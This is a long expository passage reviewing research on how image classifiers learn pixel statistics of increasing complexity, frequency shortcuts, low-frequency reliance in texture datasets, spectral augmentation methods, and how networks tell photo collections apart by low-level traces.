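A third way to order statistics is by how many pixels they involve, from first-order statistics (the means of single pixels) through covariances to the higher-order statistics behind outlines. In *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) proposed that networks learn to use these statistics roughly in that order. They called this tendency a "distributional simplicity bias".

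They first demonstrated it with a single artificial neuron that had to separate two rectangular clouds of points. Its weights initially lined up with the difference between the class means. The weights then changed to reflect the spread within each class, as in linear discriminant analysis, and finally fourth-order statistics, which brought the neuron close to the ideal rule. The neuron's rule came to depend on more properties of the data without becoming more complex, since the boundary between the classes was always a straight line.

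To study real networks, Refinetti and colleagues made synthetic copies of CIFAR-10. In the simplest copy, the images of each class were Gaussian noise with the same mean and covariances as the real class, so they contained no recognisable objects. Image-generating networks produced two more realistic copies. The researchers trained a residual network, ResNet-18, on each dataset and tested it on real photographs.

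| Training pictures | Steps during which accuracy matched training on real photographs |
|---|---|
| Gaussian noise with the right means and covariances | about 50 |
| Pictures from one generator per class | about 1,000 |
| Pictures from a more realistic generator | about 2,000 |

The match with Gaussian noise lasted 50 steps of 128 pictures each, which cover about an eighth of the training set, in a run of 200 full passes. During those steps, training on real photographs improved the network's accuracy no more than training on the noise did. The same order of learning appeared in several other designs, including a vision transformer, and in a ResNet-18 already trained on ImageNet. Refinetti and colleagues did not train networks on synthetic copies of ImageNet, which would have needed a generator for each of its 1,000 classes.

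Two networks with equal accuracy may use different rules, since they could be right about different pictures. Belrose, Pope and colleagues therefore reversed the experiment in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024). They trained networks on real pictures and, throughout training, tested them on synthetic or altered ones.

In their most informative test, they gave pictures of one class the means and covariances of another, while changing the pixels as little as possible. For a single pixel, this means shifting and stretching its range of values. If the pixel has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20 in the first class, and 140 and 40 in the second, a value of 110 becomes 160, because both are half a standard deviation above the mean. The full method adjusts all the pixels and their correlations at once. If a network uses these statistics to tell classes apart,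 it should assign the altered pictures to the second class.

On CIFAR-10, ConvNeXt networks gave the second class for more than 40% of the altered pictures at the peak, which came after 1,024 of 65,536 training steps. Guessing would give 10%, and a network unaffected by the change should score much lower because it would keep naming the original class. When Belrose and colleagues changed mainly the distribution of values at each pixel and left the correlations largely intact, the effect peaked even earlier, at about 512 steps. By the end of training, networks often gave the second class less than 10% of the time. Network size made little difference.

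This late decline shows that higher-order structure came to outweigh means and covariances, but not that the networks stopped using them. An altered picture of a cat still has most of a cat's higher-order structure, so the test sets that structure against the altered means and covariances, as the experiments with shape and texture did with those two cues.

Belrose and colleagues also tested networks on pictures generated from low-order statistics alone. Accuracy peaked earlier and at a lower level on pictures that matched only the distribution of each pixel than on pictures that also matched the covariances. For some collections, networks early in training were more accurate on pictures with independently drawn pixels than on real ones. This is probably because independent deviations mostly cancel when a network adds up evidence from thousands of pixels, whereas neighbouring pixels in a photograph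 tend to deviate in the same direction.

The decline was much smaller on MNIST's handwritten digits, where pictures generated from means and covariances are clearly readable. CIFAR-10 pictures generated the same way look nothing like cats or ships.

Belrose and colleagues offer a partial explanation for the order. For a single input x with mean m, the average loss L (the error that training tries to reduce) expands into

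$$\langle L(x)\rangle=L(m)+\tfrac12L''(m)\,\langle(x-m)^2\rangle+\tfrac16L'''(m)\,\langle(x-m)^3\rangle+\dots$$

If the loss is close to a parabola over the range of the data, the third and later terms are negligible, and only the mean and variance matter. The shrinking coefficients (1/2, 1/6, 1/24) make this plausible for a network that has barely started training. The later terms become important as training makes the function more curved. This is a reason to expect networks to learn from the mean and variance first, but it does not prove that every network does.

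None of these experiments isolates the power spectrum. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, so the covariance matrix of a class has about 4.7 million distinct entries, while the power spectrum of each colour channel has 514. The covariances also show where in the picture the values vary. Much of the early success may come from the average colour at each position.

### One pixel among 50,176

Networks reduce their dependence on low-order statistics in photographs because those statistics leave many pictures misclassified. If a simple cue is always right, training does much less to teach the network other cues. With the usual classification loss, the correction from each picture is proportional to one minus the probability that the network gives the right class. A network guessing among ten classes gives the right class a probability of 10%. Once a cue has raised this to 99%, the correction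 is 90 times weaker, so cues the network would have learned later receive almost no training signal.

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* tested networks on data in which several features each predicted the class perfectly. Some of the pictures in the 2020 experiments joined a handwritten digit to a CIFAR-10 photograph. When the researchers shuffled the digits between classes, the networks' score for separating the classes fell to about 0.5, the level of guessing. When they shuffled the photographs instead, the score stayed at a perfect 1.00. The networks had relied entirely on the digit, although the photograph predicted the class equally well in training.

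"Simple" is harder to define for ordinary photographs. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that the earlier demonstrations used partly artificial data because there was no general definition of a feature. They define simplicity bias rigorously, but only for networks with one hidden layer.

Malhotra, Evans and Bowers (2020), in *Hiding a plane with a pixel*, created an extreme case by enlarging CIFAR-10 pictures to 224 by 224 pixels and changing one of the 50,176 pixels in each. The pixel's position and colour varied a little between pictures, but their averages depended on the class. People could hardly see the changed pixel. The researchers then trained two standard convolutional networks on these pictures.

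Both networks were almost perfect on new pictures that had the pixel for their class. When Malhotra and colleagues gave the test pictures the pixel of another class, accuracy fell to chance or below. A score below chance means that the networks systematically chose the class that the pixel indicated, even though it was wrong. With no added pixel, accuracy was close to chance for one network and somewhat better for the other, so the second had kept some information about the rest of the picture.

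The networks had already trained on ImageNet, so they started with features useful for recognising objects. Common methods of preventing overfitting did not change the result. Replacing the first layer with fixed Gabor filters, which respond to short stretches of stripes, made a network much less dependent on the pixel but lowered its overall performance.

The account based on variance predicts that a linear model would learn this pixel very late, because a pixel two standard deviations from the average contributes less than 0.01% of a picture's variance. A convolutional network can learn it sooner because it does not have to work with the variance of the whole picture. Enlarging a picture makes neighbouring pixels very similar, so a small filter that subtracts neighbours gives almost zero everywhere except at the altered pixel. Enlargement can't be the whole explanation, since the results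 were similar with pictures of the original size. The pixel also predicted the class almost perfectly, while the objects in CIFAR-10 are sometimes ambiguous. A network relies first on the cues it learns fastest, but it can come to rely on a slower one if that lowers the error further.

Real photo collections rarely contain such a perfect cue. The experiment shows that any built-in preference for shape in these networks is too weak to override a perfect cue, but it does not show how much they use weaker cues when shape is also informative.

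### Whether using statistics is a shortcut at all

Batterman and Woodward place almost the opposite emphasis, arguing that the statistical structure of photographs makes it possible for networks to generalise, that is, to classify new pictures correctly. Classical learning theory gives guarantees that must hold for any distribution of data. These guarantees are almost uninformative for a network large enough to memorise its training set. Yet the same network fails on new pictures after memorising random labels and succeeds after learning real ones. Its capacity is the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the data.

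They add that networks do less well on tabular data, which lacks the smooth regions and strong local correlations of photographs, and that decision-tree methods often do better on it. A preference for simple functions therefore helps only when it suits the data, which is a good reason not to treat simplicity bias as a defect in itself.

They also argue that classification needs correlations among three or more pixels. With Wojtowytsch, they turned MNIST digits black and white and mapped, for each digit, how often two pixels a given distance and direction apart were both white. Adding a third pixel at a fixed offset made the maps for different digits, such as four and seven, easier to tell apart. They compared only the maps, without testing a classifier or reporting accuracy. The maps also pool pixel pairs from all over the picture. When Belrose and colleagues kept track of position, means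 and covariances were enough to produce readable digits.

Batterman and Woodward's argument is stronger for photographs of objects. Pairwise correlations are enough to separate many natural scenes from man-made ones, but high accuracy on CIFAR-10 evidently depends on higher-order structure. Pictures generated from the means and covariances of CIFAR-10 classes contain no visible animals or vehicles, and networks trained on them fell behind networks trained on real photographs after about 50 steps.

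An object's outline is itself a statistical regularity among many pixels, so it makes little sense to criticise a network merely for using statistics. Under the OOD definition, whether a statistic is a shortcut depends on whether it still goes with the object when the surroundings, the camera or the collection changes, not on the statistic's order. The average colour of a stained tissue sample is a first-order statistic and may be what a classifier should use. A photographer's watermark has sharp outlines and higher-order structure, but a rule that identified horses by a watermark would fail on anyone else's photographs.

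Batterman and Woodward's argument does not cover this question, because they set out to explain why networks succeed on test pictures from the same source as the training pictures. The blurred backgrounds in Corel's animal photographs were also a real regularity, and they helped a classifier with new pictures from Corel. An explanation of why networks generalise within a collection therefore applies equally to a network that recognises the animal and one that recognises the blurred background.

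## 2022 to 2026: finding frequency shortcuts inside trained networks

If training favours whichever cue separates the classes fastest, a network may recognise different classes by different parts of the spectrum. Jo and Bengio could not have seen this, because they removed the same frequencies from every class. Since 2022, a group at the University of Twente has searched trained networks for frequency shortcuts, small sets of frequencies that are enough for a network to assign pictures to a class. The first search, in *Frequency Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks* (2022), found mostly textures.

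### Four bands and four classes

In *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023) began with artificial pictures to test whether networks always learn low frequencies first. They divided the spectrum of a 32-by-32-pixel picture into four bands and made four datasets, each with a different special band. Every picture was a sum of at least eight waves, picked at random from the bands allowed for its class. They made low frequencies more likely, to imitate photographs.

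| Class | Bands | Fixed pattern of eight waves |
|---|---|---|
| A | the three ordinary bands | yes |
| B | the three ordinary bands | no |
| C | all four bands | no |
| D | the special band only | no |

In all four datasets, a ResNet-18 learned class D first, even when the special band was the highest one. Class A, with its fixed pattern, came next. The network therefore started with the most distinctive frequencies, whether they were low or high. This agrees with Pinson and colleagues' analysis of linear networks, in which the frequencies that best separate the classes grow fastest.

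Wang and colleagues then removed two of the four bands from the test pictures. In two of the datasets, the share of class C that the network recognised changed by only about one percentage point. They took this as a sign of a shortcut, because class C contains all four bands and the network was using only some of them. But a network can use only some of the bands and still follow a correct rule. If the special band is the first and only the first and fourth bands remain, class D has waves in the first, class B in the fourth, and class C in both, so the network can correctly identify class C by checking for both.

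### Which classes have unusual spectra

For photographs, Wang and colleagues devised a metric that compares the average amplitude spectra of the classes. Let E_i(u,v) be the average amplitude of class i at the frequency with u cycles across the picture and v down. The score of class i at that frequency is

$$D_i(u,v)=\sum_{j\neq i}\operatorname{sign}\big(E_i(u,v)-E_j(u,v)\big)$$

The score rises by 1 for each other class that has less amplitude at that frequency and falls by 1 for each that has more. With ten classes, it runs from −9 to 9.

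They applied it to ImageNet-10, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Zebras scored high over much of the middle and high frequencies, as one would expect from their stripes. Hummingbirds scored low at almost all frequencies. This may be because photographs of hummingbirds often have a blurred background, the same habit of photographers that revealed which pictures in the Corel library contained animals. Container ships had extra amplitude at the frequencies that form horizontal and vertical lines.

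The metric is crude because it counts a 1% difference as much as a twofold one and leaves out the spread within each class, which can make a difference between averages nearly useless. Wang and colleagues themselves say that it should not be used directly to predict which class a network learns first.

Researchers tested a ResNet-18 on low-pass and high-pass pictures during its first 1,200 training steps. Its "zebra" labels were correct more often than most of its other labels, and it found a larger share of the hummingbirds than of most other classes. The zebra result is the stronger one. Low-pass filtering removes high-frequency power from every picture, which makes every spectrum more like a hummingbird's. A network that labelled all smooth pictures as hummingbirds would find nearly all the real ones, but it would also mislabel many dogs and trucks.

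### Deleting one frequency at a time

A network may not use a difference between average spectra, so Wang and colleagues also searched for the frequencies that a trained network relies on. For zebras, they deleted each frequency in turn, one at a time, from every colour channel of all the zebra pictures and recorded how much the network's loss rose. They kept the 5% of frequencies that caused the largest rises, which they called the class's "dominant frequency map".

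The last step is to filter the test pictures of all ten classes with the zebra map and calculate two rates. The hit rate, or true positive rate, is the share of zebra pictures that the network still labels "zebra", and the false positive rate is the share of other pictures that it labels "zebra".

The 2022 search instead went through the frequencies in sequence and permanently deleted each one that seemed unimportant, so the result depended on the order. If two waves carry the same information and the network can use either, the search deletes whichever it tests first and keeps the other, which has become essential. Putting each frequency back before testing the next removes the dependence on order, but then deleting either wave alone doesn't raise the loss, so both rank low and the map may include neither.

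The table shows some of the results for maps with 5% of the frequencies. The test set had 50 pictures of each class, so the last column can be calculated from the other two rates. Guessing would give 10% in that column.

| Network | Class | Hits | False positives | Share of pictures with this label that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Siamese cat | 80% | 4% | 71% |
| ResNet-18 | Zebra | 80% | 12% | 43% |
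| ResNet-18 | Container ship | 54% | 19% | 24% |
| ResNet-18 | Airliner | 8% | 0.4% | 67% |
| ResNet-50 | Airliner | 54% | 22% | 21% |
| VGG-16 | Container ship | 70% | 42% | 16% |
| ResNet-18, stylised training | Siamese cat | 98% | 55% | 17% |

For six of the ten classes, including airliners, the ordinary ResNet-18 recognised fewer than 15% of the filtered pictures. It recognised 92% of unfiltered pictures, so for most classes it needed either more than 5% of the frequencies or a set that the search had missed.

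Wang and colleagues identify a shortcut when both rates are high. They reason that false positives show how strongly a set of frequencies pushes the network towards one answer. By that standard, the ordinary ResNet-18 had shortcuts for zebras and container ships, but not for Siamese cats.

Adding the two rates together as evidence is questionable, though, because they measure different things. If a network has many hits and few false positives, the surviving waves differ between classes and the network can use the difference. If it also has many false positives, it gives the same answer to almost anything filtered this way. The network with stylised training labelled 295 of the 500 filtered pictures "Siamese cat", and 246 of those showed something else, so its 98% hit rate is weak evidence of how it recognises cats. With 10% of the frequencies instead of 5%, its false positives fell from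 55% to 10% while its hits fell only to 88%, so the diagnosis also depends on the cutoff.

Keeping 5% of a picture's frequencies can still preserve much of its content. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels, the usual input size for ImageNet networks, has 50,176 Fourier coefficients per colour channel, so 5% is about 2,500, more than twice as many as a whole CIFAR-10 picture has. Keeping the 2,500 lowest would be ordinary low-pass filtering with a radius of about 28 cycles per image, and most objects would still be easy to recognise. The maps in the 2023 experiments were more scattered, and the filtered examples look badly damaged. But Wang and colleagues judged the damage by eye, as Jo and Bengio had, and the map for Siamese cats leaned towards low frequencies.

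The maps also worked on a vision transformer, a different kind of network. Given only the frequencies chosen for the ResNet-18 with stylised training, it recognised 92% of container ships and 82% of Siamese cats, with false positive rates of 25% and 22%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the shortcuts come from the data and not from a particular network design. That seems likely, although a filter that made every image look like a ship would also work on both networks.

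### Searching for sets of frequencies

Deleting frequencies one at a time is too slow for all of ImageNet. A picture of the usual size has about 25,000 distinct frequencies, counting each mirror-image pair as one, and testing each on the 50,000 validation pictures would take more than a billion classifications. In *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025) estimate that this would take about 8,500 hours, nearly a year. Their new search takes about 220 hours, or nine days.

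The search works from coarse to fine and tests sets of frequencies together. It starts with large blocks of the spectrum, keeps some of them in the pictures of a class, deletes the rest, and checks how well the network still recognises the class. It then splits the blocks that gave the best recognition into smaller ones and repeats the test until only a small part of the spectrum remains.

On ImageNet-10, the new search found much better sets of about the same size.

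| Class | Hits, one frequency at a time | Hits, coarse to fine |
|---|---|---|
| Siamese cat | 80% | 98% |
| Airliner | 8% | 88% |

Many frequencies may carry the same information about airliners, which would explain the jump. Deleting any one of them would then do little damage, so the older ranking would be mostly noise. A search that tests whole sets of frequencies can still find a sufficient set.

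However, the 2025 results have a serious gap because they include only hit rates. A search for the filter with the most hits will favour any filter that makes all pictures look like the target class, since false positives don't lower its score. The 2023 results show that such filters exist. The stylised network's map for Siamese cats had a 98% hit rate, the same as the 2025 search achieved, but with that map the network also classified more than half of the other pictures as Siamese cats.

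A network trained on ImageNet recognised 66% of the pictures in the class "window screen" when they were whole and 94% when they were filtered to keep only a few frequencies. The filtering may have made the screens easier to recognise. A screen is a fine, regular mesh, so its power lies at a few frequencies, and keeping only those would remove the view behind the screen and leave the mesh. But keeping a few scattered frequencies also turns any other picture into overlapping stripes, which look rather like a mesh, so the network may label other filtered pictures as window screens too. If it did so for just 1% of the other filtered validation pictures, there would be about 500 false alarms against 47 correct identifications.

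Checking this would take one pass over the validation pictures for each of the 1,000 classes, or 50 million classifications, which is much less computation than the search. A second useful control would be a random set with the same number of frequencies in each band, to see how many hits a class gets without any search.

### Shortcut classes on unfamiliar pictures

A set of frequencies can be sufficient for classification without being a shortcut in the OOD sense, which requires that the rule fail when the cue appears without the object or the object without the cue. Wang and colleagues compared classes with and without frequency shortcuts on the full ImageNet. Networks classified the shortcut classes better than the others in corrupted photographs. In sketches and other renditions, such as paintings, they classified the shortcut classes either no better than the others or worse.

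Reliance on texture would explain both results. Mild noise or fog leaves much of an object's surface pattern in place, but a pencil sketch has none of it, so a network that depends on texture can do well on corrupted photographs and poorly on sketches. However, the comparison is between different classes, so it does not isolate the effect of the shortcut. Zebras and window screens may be easy to recognise in photographs and hard to recognise in drawings for reasons unrelated to how a network learned them.

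In a more targeted test in 2023, Wang and colleagues collected 700 artworks, toys and other renditions of ten classes related to those in ImageNet-10. Some of these classes shared a suspected cue with their ImageNet-10 counterpart, and others lacked it. Fishing vessels replaced container ships, tabby cats replaced Siamese cats, and horses replaced zebras, which have a similar shape but also have stripes. The ordinary ResNet-18 classified 37% of all the pictures correctly, and 3% of the horses.

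Here "right" means that the network called the horse a zebra. It is hard to count any other answer as a failure, since people tell the two animals apart by their stripes. The evidence for familiar cues is also mixed. Fishing vessels scored above the overall average in five of the six networks tested, but tabby cats did so in only one. A single example is more convincing than the scores. A network confidently labelled a person in zebra-patterned clothes "zebra", even though the image had stripes but no zebra.

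### Low frequencies in pictures of surfaces

In the Twente group's examples, the suspect cue is often a fine texture. In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) found nearly the reverse in image collections where the classifier should use texture. These included microscope pictures of bowel tissue, photographs of fabrics, and ground surfaces such as grass and leaves.

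They split each picture with a cosine transform and grouped the waves into diagonals of similar frequency. They then deleted one diagonal at a time from the test pictures to measure how much each contributed to accuracy. In a ResNet-50, the lowest diagonal contributed 28% for ground surfaces and 24% for tissue, and the contributions fell quickly after the first few diagonals. On CIFAR-10 the contributions were much more even.

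The lowest diagonal contains a single coefficient, the mean of the colour channel. Much of this dependence is therefore on average colour and brightness. Consistent with this, shrinking the ground pictures from 224 pixels to 56 raised the lowest diagonal's contribution from 28% to 47%. Shrinking removes the fine pattern but leaves the average colour unchanged.

A network may lose accuracy after such a deletion only because the altered pictures differ from those it was trained on. To address this, Şirin and colleagues deleted low frequencies from the training pictures as well and trained new networks from scratch. Accuracy on ordinary test pictures rose by up to 10%. On tissue images, a ResNet-50 improved from 84% to 88%, close to the 90% of a specialised network with more than ten times as many weights. The higher frequencies evidently contained better information, which the networks had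 not fully used when the training pictures also contained low frequencies.

Şirin and colleagues use the term "shortcut" when a network relies heavily on low frequencies and improves when they are removed. This stretches the meaning of the term, because these networks were already losing accuracy on ordinary test pictures.

Şirin and colleagues attribute the problem to shading, camera effects and other features of the background, which are easy to learn but predict the class poorly. The variance of the inputs could also be responsible. For fabrics, the best result came from deleting 17 diagonals, which hold only 153 of the 50,176 coefficients in each channel but about half of the variance if power falls as 1/f². Along one axis of such a picture, the strongest wave has about 50,000 times the power of the weakest before the deletion and about 170 times after it. In a linear model, this would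 greatly narrow the gap between the fastest and slowest directions of learning. They also rescaled the pruned pictures to a standard spread. The deletion may therefore have helped by making fine detail easier to learn, even if the low frequencies were not misleading. Keeping the low frequencies but scaling them down would separate the two explanations.

Their largest gain, up to 40%, came on pictures with artificial fog. They deleted the low frequencies after adding the fog, which is mostly a low-frequency change, so the filter removed much of it. Yin and colleagues' network, whose inputs passed through a high-pass filter, had classified foggy pictures more accurately for the same reason. Ordinary photographs with unfamiliar backgrounds, such as rabbits on grass or rock, give better evidence of what the networks had learned. Deleting low frequencies raised accuracy on these photographs by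 8% in one test and 4% in another.

The benefit was far from universal. Accuracy on blurred pictures sometimes rose and sometimes fell, because the retrained networks relied on the detail that blur destroys. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose by only 0.6%. For satellite and galaxy pictures, it fell by about 1% on ordinary test pictures but rose by 3% to 7% on corrupted ones. On pictures of ground surfaces, DINOv2's accuracy rose slightly, while CLIP's dropped sharply. Both models had already been trained on whole pictures, and only a linear layer on top of them was trained on the pruned ones, so CLIP may have handled the unfamiliar input badly.

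### Changing the frequencies during training

Permanently deleting frequencies also discards any information they carry about the object. Other researchers have tried to keep the whole spectrum while making the suspect frequencies less predictive of the class.

Wang, Brune and colleagues (2023), in *DFM-X*, used the maps from a trained CIFAR-10 network to alter a share of the training pictures for a new one. Each altered picture kept only the frequencies in another class's map. For example, a picture of a cat might keep only the frequencies that had identified trucks but still be labelled "cat", so those frequencies no longer point only to trucks. The table gives accuracy on original and corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures. DFM-X altered half of the training pictures for ResNet-18 and 30% for ResNet-34. AugMix, the main competing method, blends several randomly altered versions of a picture.

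| Network | Training | Originals | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Ordinary | 92.2% | 77.5% |
| ResNet-18 | DFM-X | 92.1% | 81.4% |
| ResNet-18 | AugMix | 93.4% | 83.5% |
| ResNet-18 | Both | 92.0% | 84.6% |
| ResNet-34 | Ordinary | 93.0% | 79.8% |
| ResNet-34 | DFM-X | 93.8% | 82.3% |
| ResNet-34 | AugMix | 92.2% | 83.7% |
| ResNet-34 | Both | 93.5% | 86.4% |

DFM-X improved accuracy on corrupted pictures and barely lowered it on originals, but it helped less than AugMix, which takes no account of shortcuts. Adding DFM-X to AugMix raised ResNet-18's accuracy by another percentage point on corrupted pictures but lowered it by more than a point on originals. The larger network improved on both. Accuracy rose much more on noisy pictures than on blurred ones, where the gain was slight.

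Wang and colleagues attribute the gains to the networks having to use a wider range of frequencies. They did not search the new networks for shortcuts or compare their maps with random sets of frequencies of the same size. Deleting random frequencies would also force a network to use a wider range, so the gains may not depend on having found the right frequencies.

Amplitude mixing does without a search. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Fourier-based Framework for Domain Generalization*, combined the phases of one picture with a blend of its own amplitudes and another picture's:

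$$\hat A_1=(1-\lambda)A_1+\lambda A_2$$

They drew λ at random for each picture, for instance between 0 and 1. The idea is that phase holds the object's shape while amplitude holds style, so the network should learn to ignore amplitude. The method weakens a spectral cue without removing it. If the second picture can be of any class, the average difference in amplitude between two classes is multiplied by 1 − λ, so about half remains on average. The unaltered pictures also stay in the training set.

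Xu and colleagues tested their method on images of digits, training on three collections and testing on a fourth. Average accuracy rose from 73.7% to 81.5%. Part of the gain may come from a second component, which trained the network to match its answers to those of a slowly updated copy of itself on altered and unaltered pictures. Kim, Li and Hospedales (2023), in *Domain Generalisation via Domain Adaptation*, found that amplitude mixing improved little on ordinary training, with or without that component. They were proposing a rival method, which generates amplitudes that are as difficult as possible for the network, so they had no particular reason to make amplitude mixing look good.

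Of these groups, only He, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Combating Frequency Simplicity-biased Learning for Domain Generalization*, measured shortcuts after applying their method. The method has two parts, both guided by the network's errors during training. One shifts the average and spread of the low-frequency amplitudes in whatever direction raises the loss. The other deletes amplitudes to which the network is especially sensitive. They then ran the 2023 filter test on ImageNet-10 and averaged the results over the ten classes. The AutoAugment row shows the 2023 results averaged in the same way.

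| Training of ResNet-18 | Average hits | Average false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 28.6% | 4.1% |
| AugMix | 24.2% | 4.6% |
| Stylised pictures | 25.0% | 9.0% |
| Xu and colleagues' method | 27.4% | 4.8% |
| Shifted low frequencies only | 26.5% | 6.8% |
| Deleted amplitudes only | 28.0% | 8.3% |
| Both parts | 21.2% | 3.0% |
| AutoAugment | 7.2% | 1.1% |

He et al. take lower numbers to mean fewer shortcuts, and conclude that their method suppresses shortcuts while earlier ones add to them. The table supports this only partly, since AugMix lowered the hit rate and barely changed the false positives. AutoAugment, which their comparison leaves out, scored far lower on both measures than their own method. That result is hard to interpret because the network trained with AutoAugment was also less accurate on whole pictures. With maps twice the size, it recognised about two thirds of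 the zebras and Siamese cats, so it may have used the same kinds of cue spread over more frequencies.

The measure also does not track accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of pictures. He and colleagues trained networks on one style of picture from the PACS collection, such as photographs, and tested them on the others, such as cartoons and sketches. Accuracy rose from 46.1% with ordinary training to 67.9% with the full method, which also rewarded consistent answers to altered and unaltered pictures. Another frequency-based method reached 70.4%. The full method still reached 66.5% without the deletion of amplitudes and 63.9% without the shifted low frequencies. Yet on ImageNet-10, each part used alone had raised false positives well above those of ordinary training. If frequency shortcuts were the main obstacle to recognising cartoons and sketches, treatments that increased them should not have brought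 most of the improvement. Either something else is the main obstacle or the filter test does not measure shortcuts well. He and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet established how robust the test is.

Shao and colleagues separated the two questions more clearly by measuring how training altered both a network's use of frequencies and its robustness to adversarial changes. They steered some networks towards a single band, and also tried to reproduce the brain-guided networks' whole pattern of frequency use without brain data. To do this, they trained networks on a mix of pictures, some of which preserved the phases of only the lowest frequencies and others only those between 28 and 56 cycles per image. The new networks used frequencies in much the same way as the brain-guided ones, but they were easier to fool than ordinarily trained networks, and their internal responses were no more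 like those of the visual cortex. Shao and colleagues suggest that such training teaches a network which frequencies to use, but not which information to extract from them.

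## 2011 to 2026: telling photo collections and generated images apart by low-level traces

When a network names an object, it may use both the object's shape and its spectrum, which are hard to separate. Knowing what a picture shows is much less help in identifying the photo collection it came from, or in telling photographs from pictures made by a generative network. Networks can do well at both tasks, partly by using low-level traces, the small regularities that resizing, compression or generating software leaves in the pixels. It is harder to find out how much of their success comes from these traces, because collections also differ in what they show.

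### Naming the collection

In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (2011), Torralba and Efros trained a linear classifier on simple hand-designed descriptions of 1,000 pictures from each of twelve research collections, including Corel and ImageNet. The classifier identified the right collection 39% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing. Accuracy was still rising as they added training pictures.

Much of this came from content, since some collections favoured cities and others countryside. Torralba and Efros therefore repeated the test with cars cropped from five collections, and the classifier identified the source collection 61% of the time, against 20% for guessing. Cropping removed the surroundings, but the car images still differed between collections. Caltech-101 had mostly side views, and ImageNet had many racing cars.

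The differences also affected object recognition. Classifiers that identified pictures containing cars had an average precision (a measure of how well they ranked those pictures above the rest) of 53.4% on the collection they were trained on and 27.5% on the others.

Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the game with much larger collections, which their makers had meant to be varied. The main test used YFCC, a collection of Flickr photographs, and CC and DataComp, two collections of captioned web pictures. A network trained on a million pictures from each correctly identified which collection a new picture came from 84.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Twenty machine-learning researchers averaged 45.4%, although they could browse the labelled training pictures for as long as they liked.

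The network had not simply memorised its training pictures. When Liu and He drew three "collections" at random from YFCC alone, a network could memorise a limited number of pictures but scored no better than chance on new ones.

Liu and He tested for low-level traces by altering the training and test pictures in the same way. Accuracy was 78.1% with strong blur, 75.1% with strong noise, 78.4% after shrinking the pictures to 64 by 64 pixels and 68.4% at 32 by 32. They concluded that networks use more than low-level traces.

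If a classifier still has some accuracy after the images are altered, that accuracy must come from information that survived the alteration, but this information isn't necessarily about the images' content. For instance, average colour survives blurring and shrinking.

### What identifies a collection

In *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024) reduced pictures from the same three collections to one kind of information at a time and trained a new network on each version. They trained for less time than Liu and He, so accuracy on whole pictures was slightly lower.

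| What the network received | Correct collection |
|---|---|
| Whole picture | 82.0% |
| High frequencies only, in grey | 79.2% |
| Picture rebuilt by an autoencoder | 77.4% |
| Outlines of objects | 73.2% |
| Low frequencies only, in grey | 70.4% |
| One-sentence caption | 63.8% |
| Pixels in random order | 52.2% |
| Average colour | 48.5% |

The average colour of a picture was enough to beat the human score of 45.4%, mainly because YFCC's photographs are darker than the others. People could have seen that difference too, so their low score partly reflects a lack of practice and does not show that the network's cues were invisible.

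The two filters divided each picture at a radius of 40 cycles per image. If power falls as 1/f², the low-frequency part of a 224-by-224-pixel picture has about 78% of the variance in 10% of the coefficients. The high-frequency part has the other 22% or so but gave the higher accuracy. This fits the earlier calculation for Gaussian noise, in which evidence grows with the number of coefficients, not with their power.

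Dividing a picture by frequency does not separate processing traces from content. High-pass pictures contain the outlines of objects, and outlines alone gave 73.2% accuracy. Low-pass pictures contain the scene's layout, but also its overall brightness.

When Zeng and colleagues cut pictures into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and shuffled them, the network's accuracy stayed within about two points of the original. Patches this small rarely contain a whole object, so the network must have been able to use local patterns. These could be traces of processing, but they could also be lettering, foliage or the plain white backgrounds of product pictures.

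The captions are the best evidence that content helps tell the collections apart. A vision-language model described each picture in a sentence, and a text classifier predicted the collection from that sentence alone. A caption has no pixels, so compression and resizing could affect it only by changing how the model described the picture. Zeng and colleagues also used a single image generator to make new pictures from the captions of all three collections, and a network sorted these pictures by collection with 58.1% accuracy.

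### The dispute over resolution

Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026) argue in *What Are We Really Measuring?* that a network given the whole picture tells collections apart mainly by traces of the picture's original size. DataComp has many pictures around 100 pixels wide, while sizes around 640 pixels are common in CC. The captions and filters don't show what a network uses when it has the whole picture.

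This difference remains after every picture is resized to 224 by 224 pixels. A picture 100 pixels wide can hold no frequencies above 50 cycles per image, while one 224 pixels wide can hold frequencies up to 112. Enlarging the smaller picture adds almost no power above 50 cycles, whereas a picture reduced from 640 pixels has power throughout that range. The original size therefore affects the high end of the power spectrum, whatever the picture shows.

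Networks pick up such differences. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, trained linear probes on the internal features of 47 networks. Probes on the best networks trained on captioned pictures identified with over 80% accuracy which of three resizing settings had been used. Even with the central 95% of each picture covered, probes on some networks identified the camera's maker with over 30% accuracy, compared with 11% for random guessing among nine makers.

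Saleknia and Sabokrou took networks trained to identify which of the three collections an image came from and tested them on artificial textures without objects. The networks assigned 75% to 83% of the textures made at 100 by 100 pixels to DataComp, and 49% to 57% of those made at 640 by 640 to CC. So original size affects the answer when a picture has no recognisable content, though this doesn't show how much size matters in an ordinary photograph.

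A second experiment reduced every picture to 112 pixels before enlarging it to 224. Accuracy fell from 84–87% to 68–72%. The extra step removes most of the difference between enlarged and reduced pictures, but it also removes real detail.

In a third experiment, they resized each picture to 224 pixels and back to its original size, then subtracted one version from the other. Networks trained on these differences were right 88% to 89% of the time, slightly more often than those trained on the pictures. A picture smaller than 224 pixels loses almost nothing when software enlarges it and reduces it again, so the difference is nearly blank, while a larger picture leaves visible outlines. The subtraction therefore makes the original size much more obvious than it is in the picture, and it leaves some of the content.

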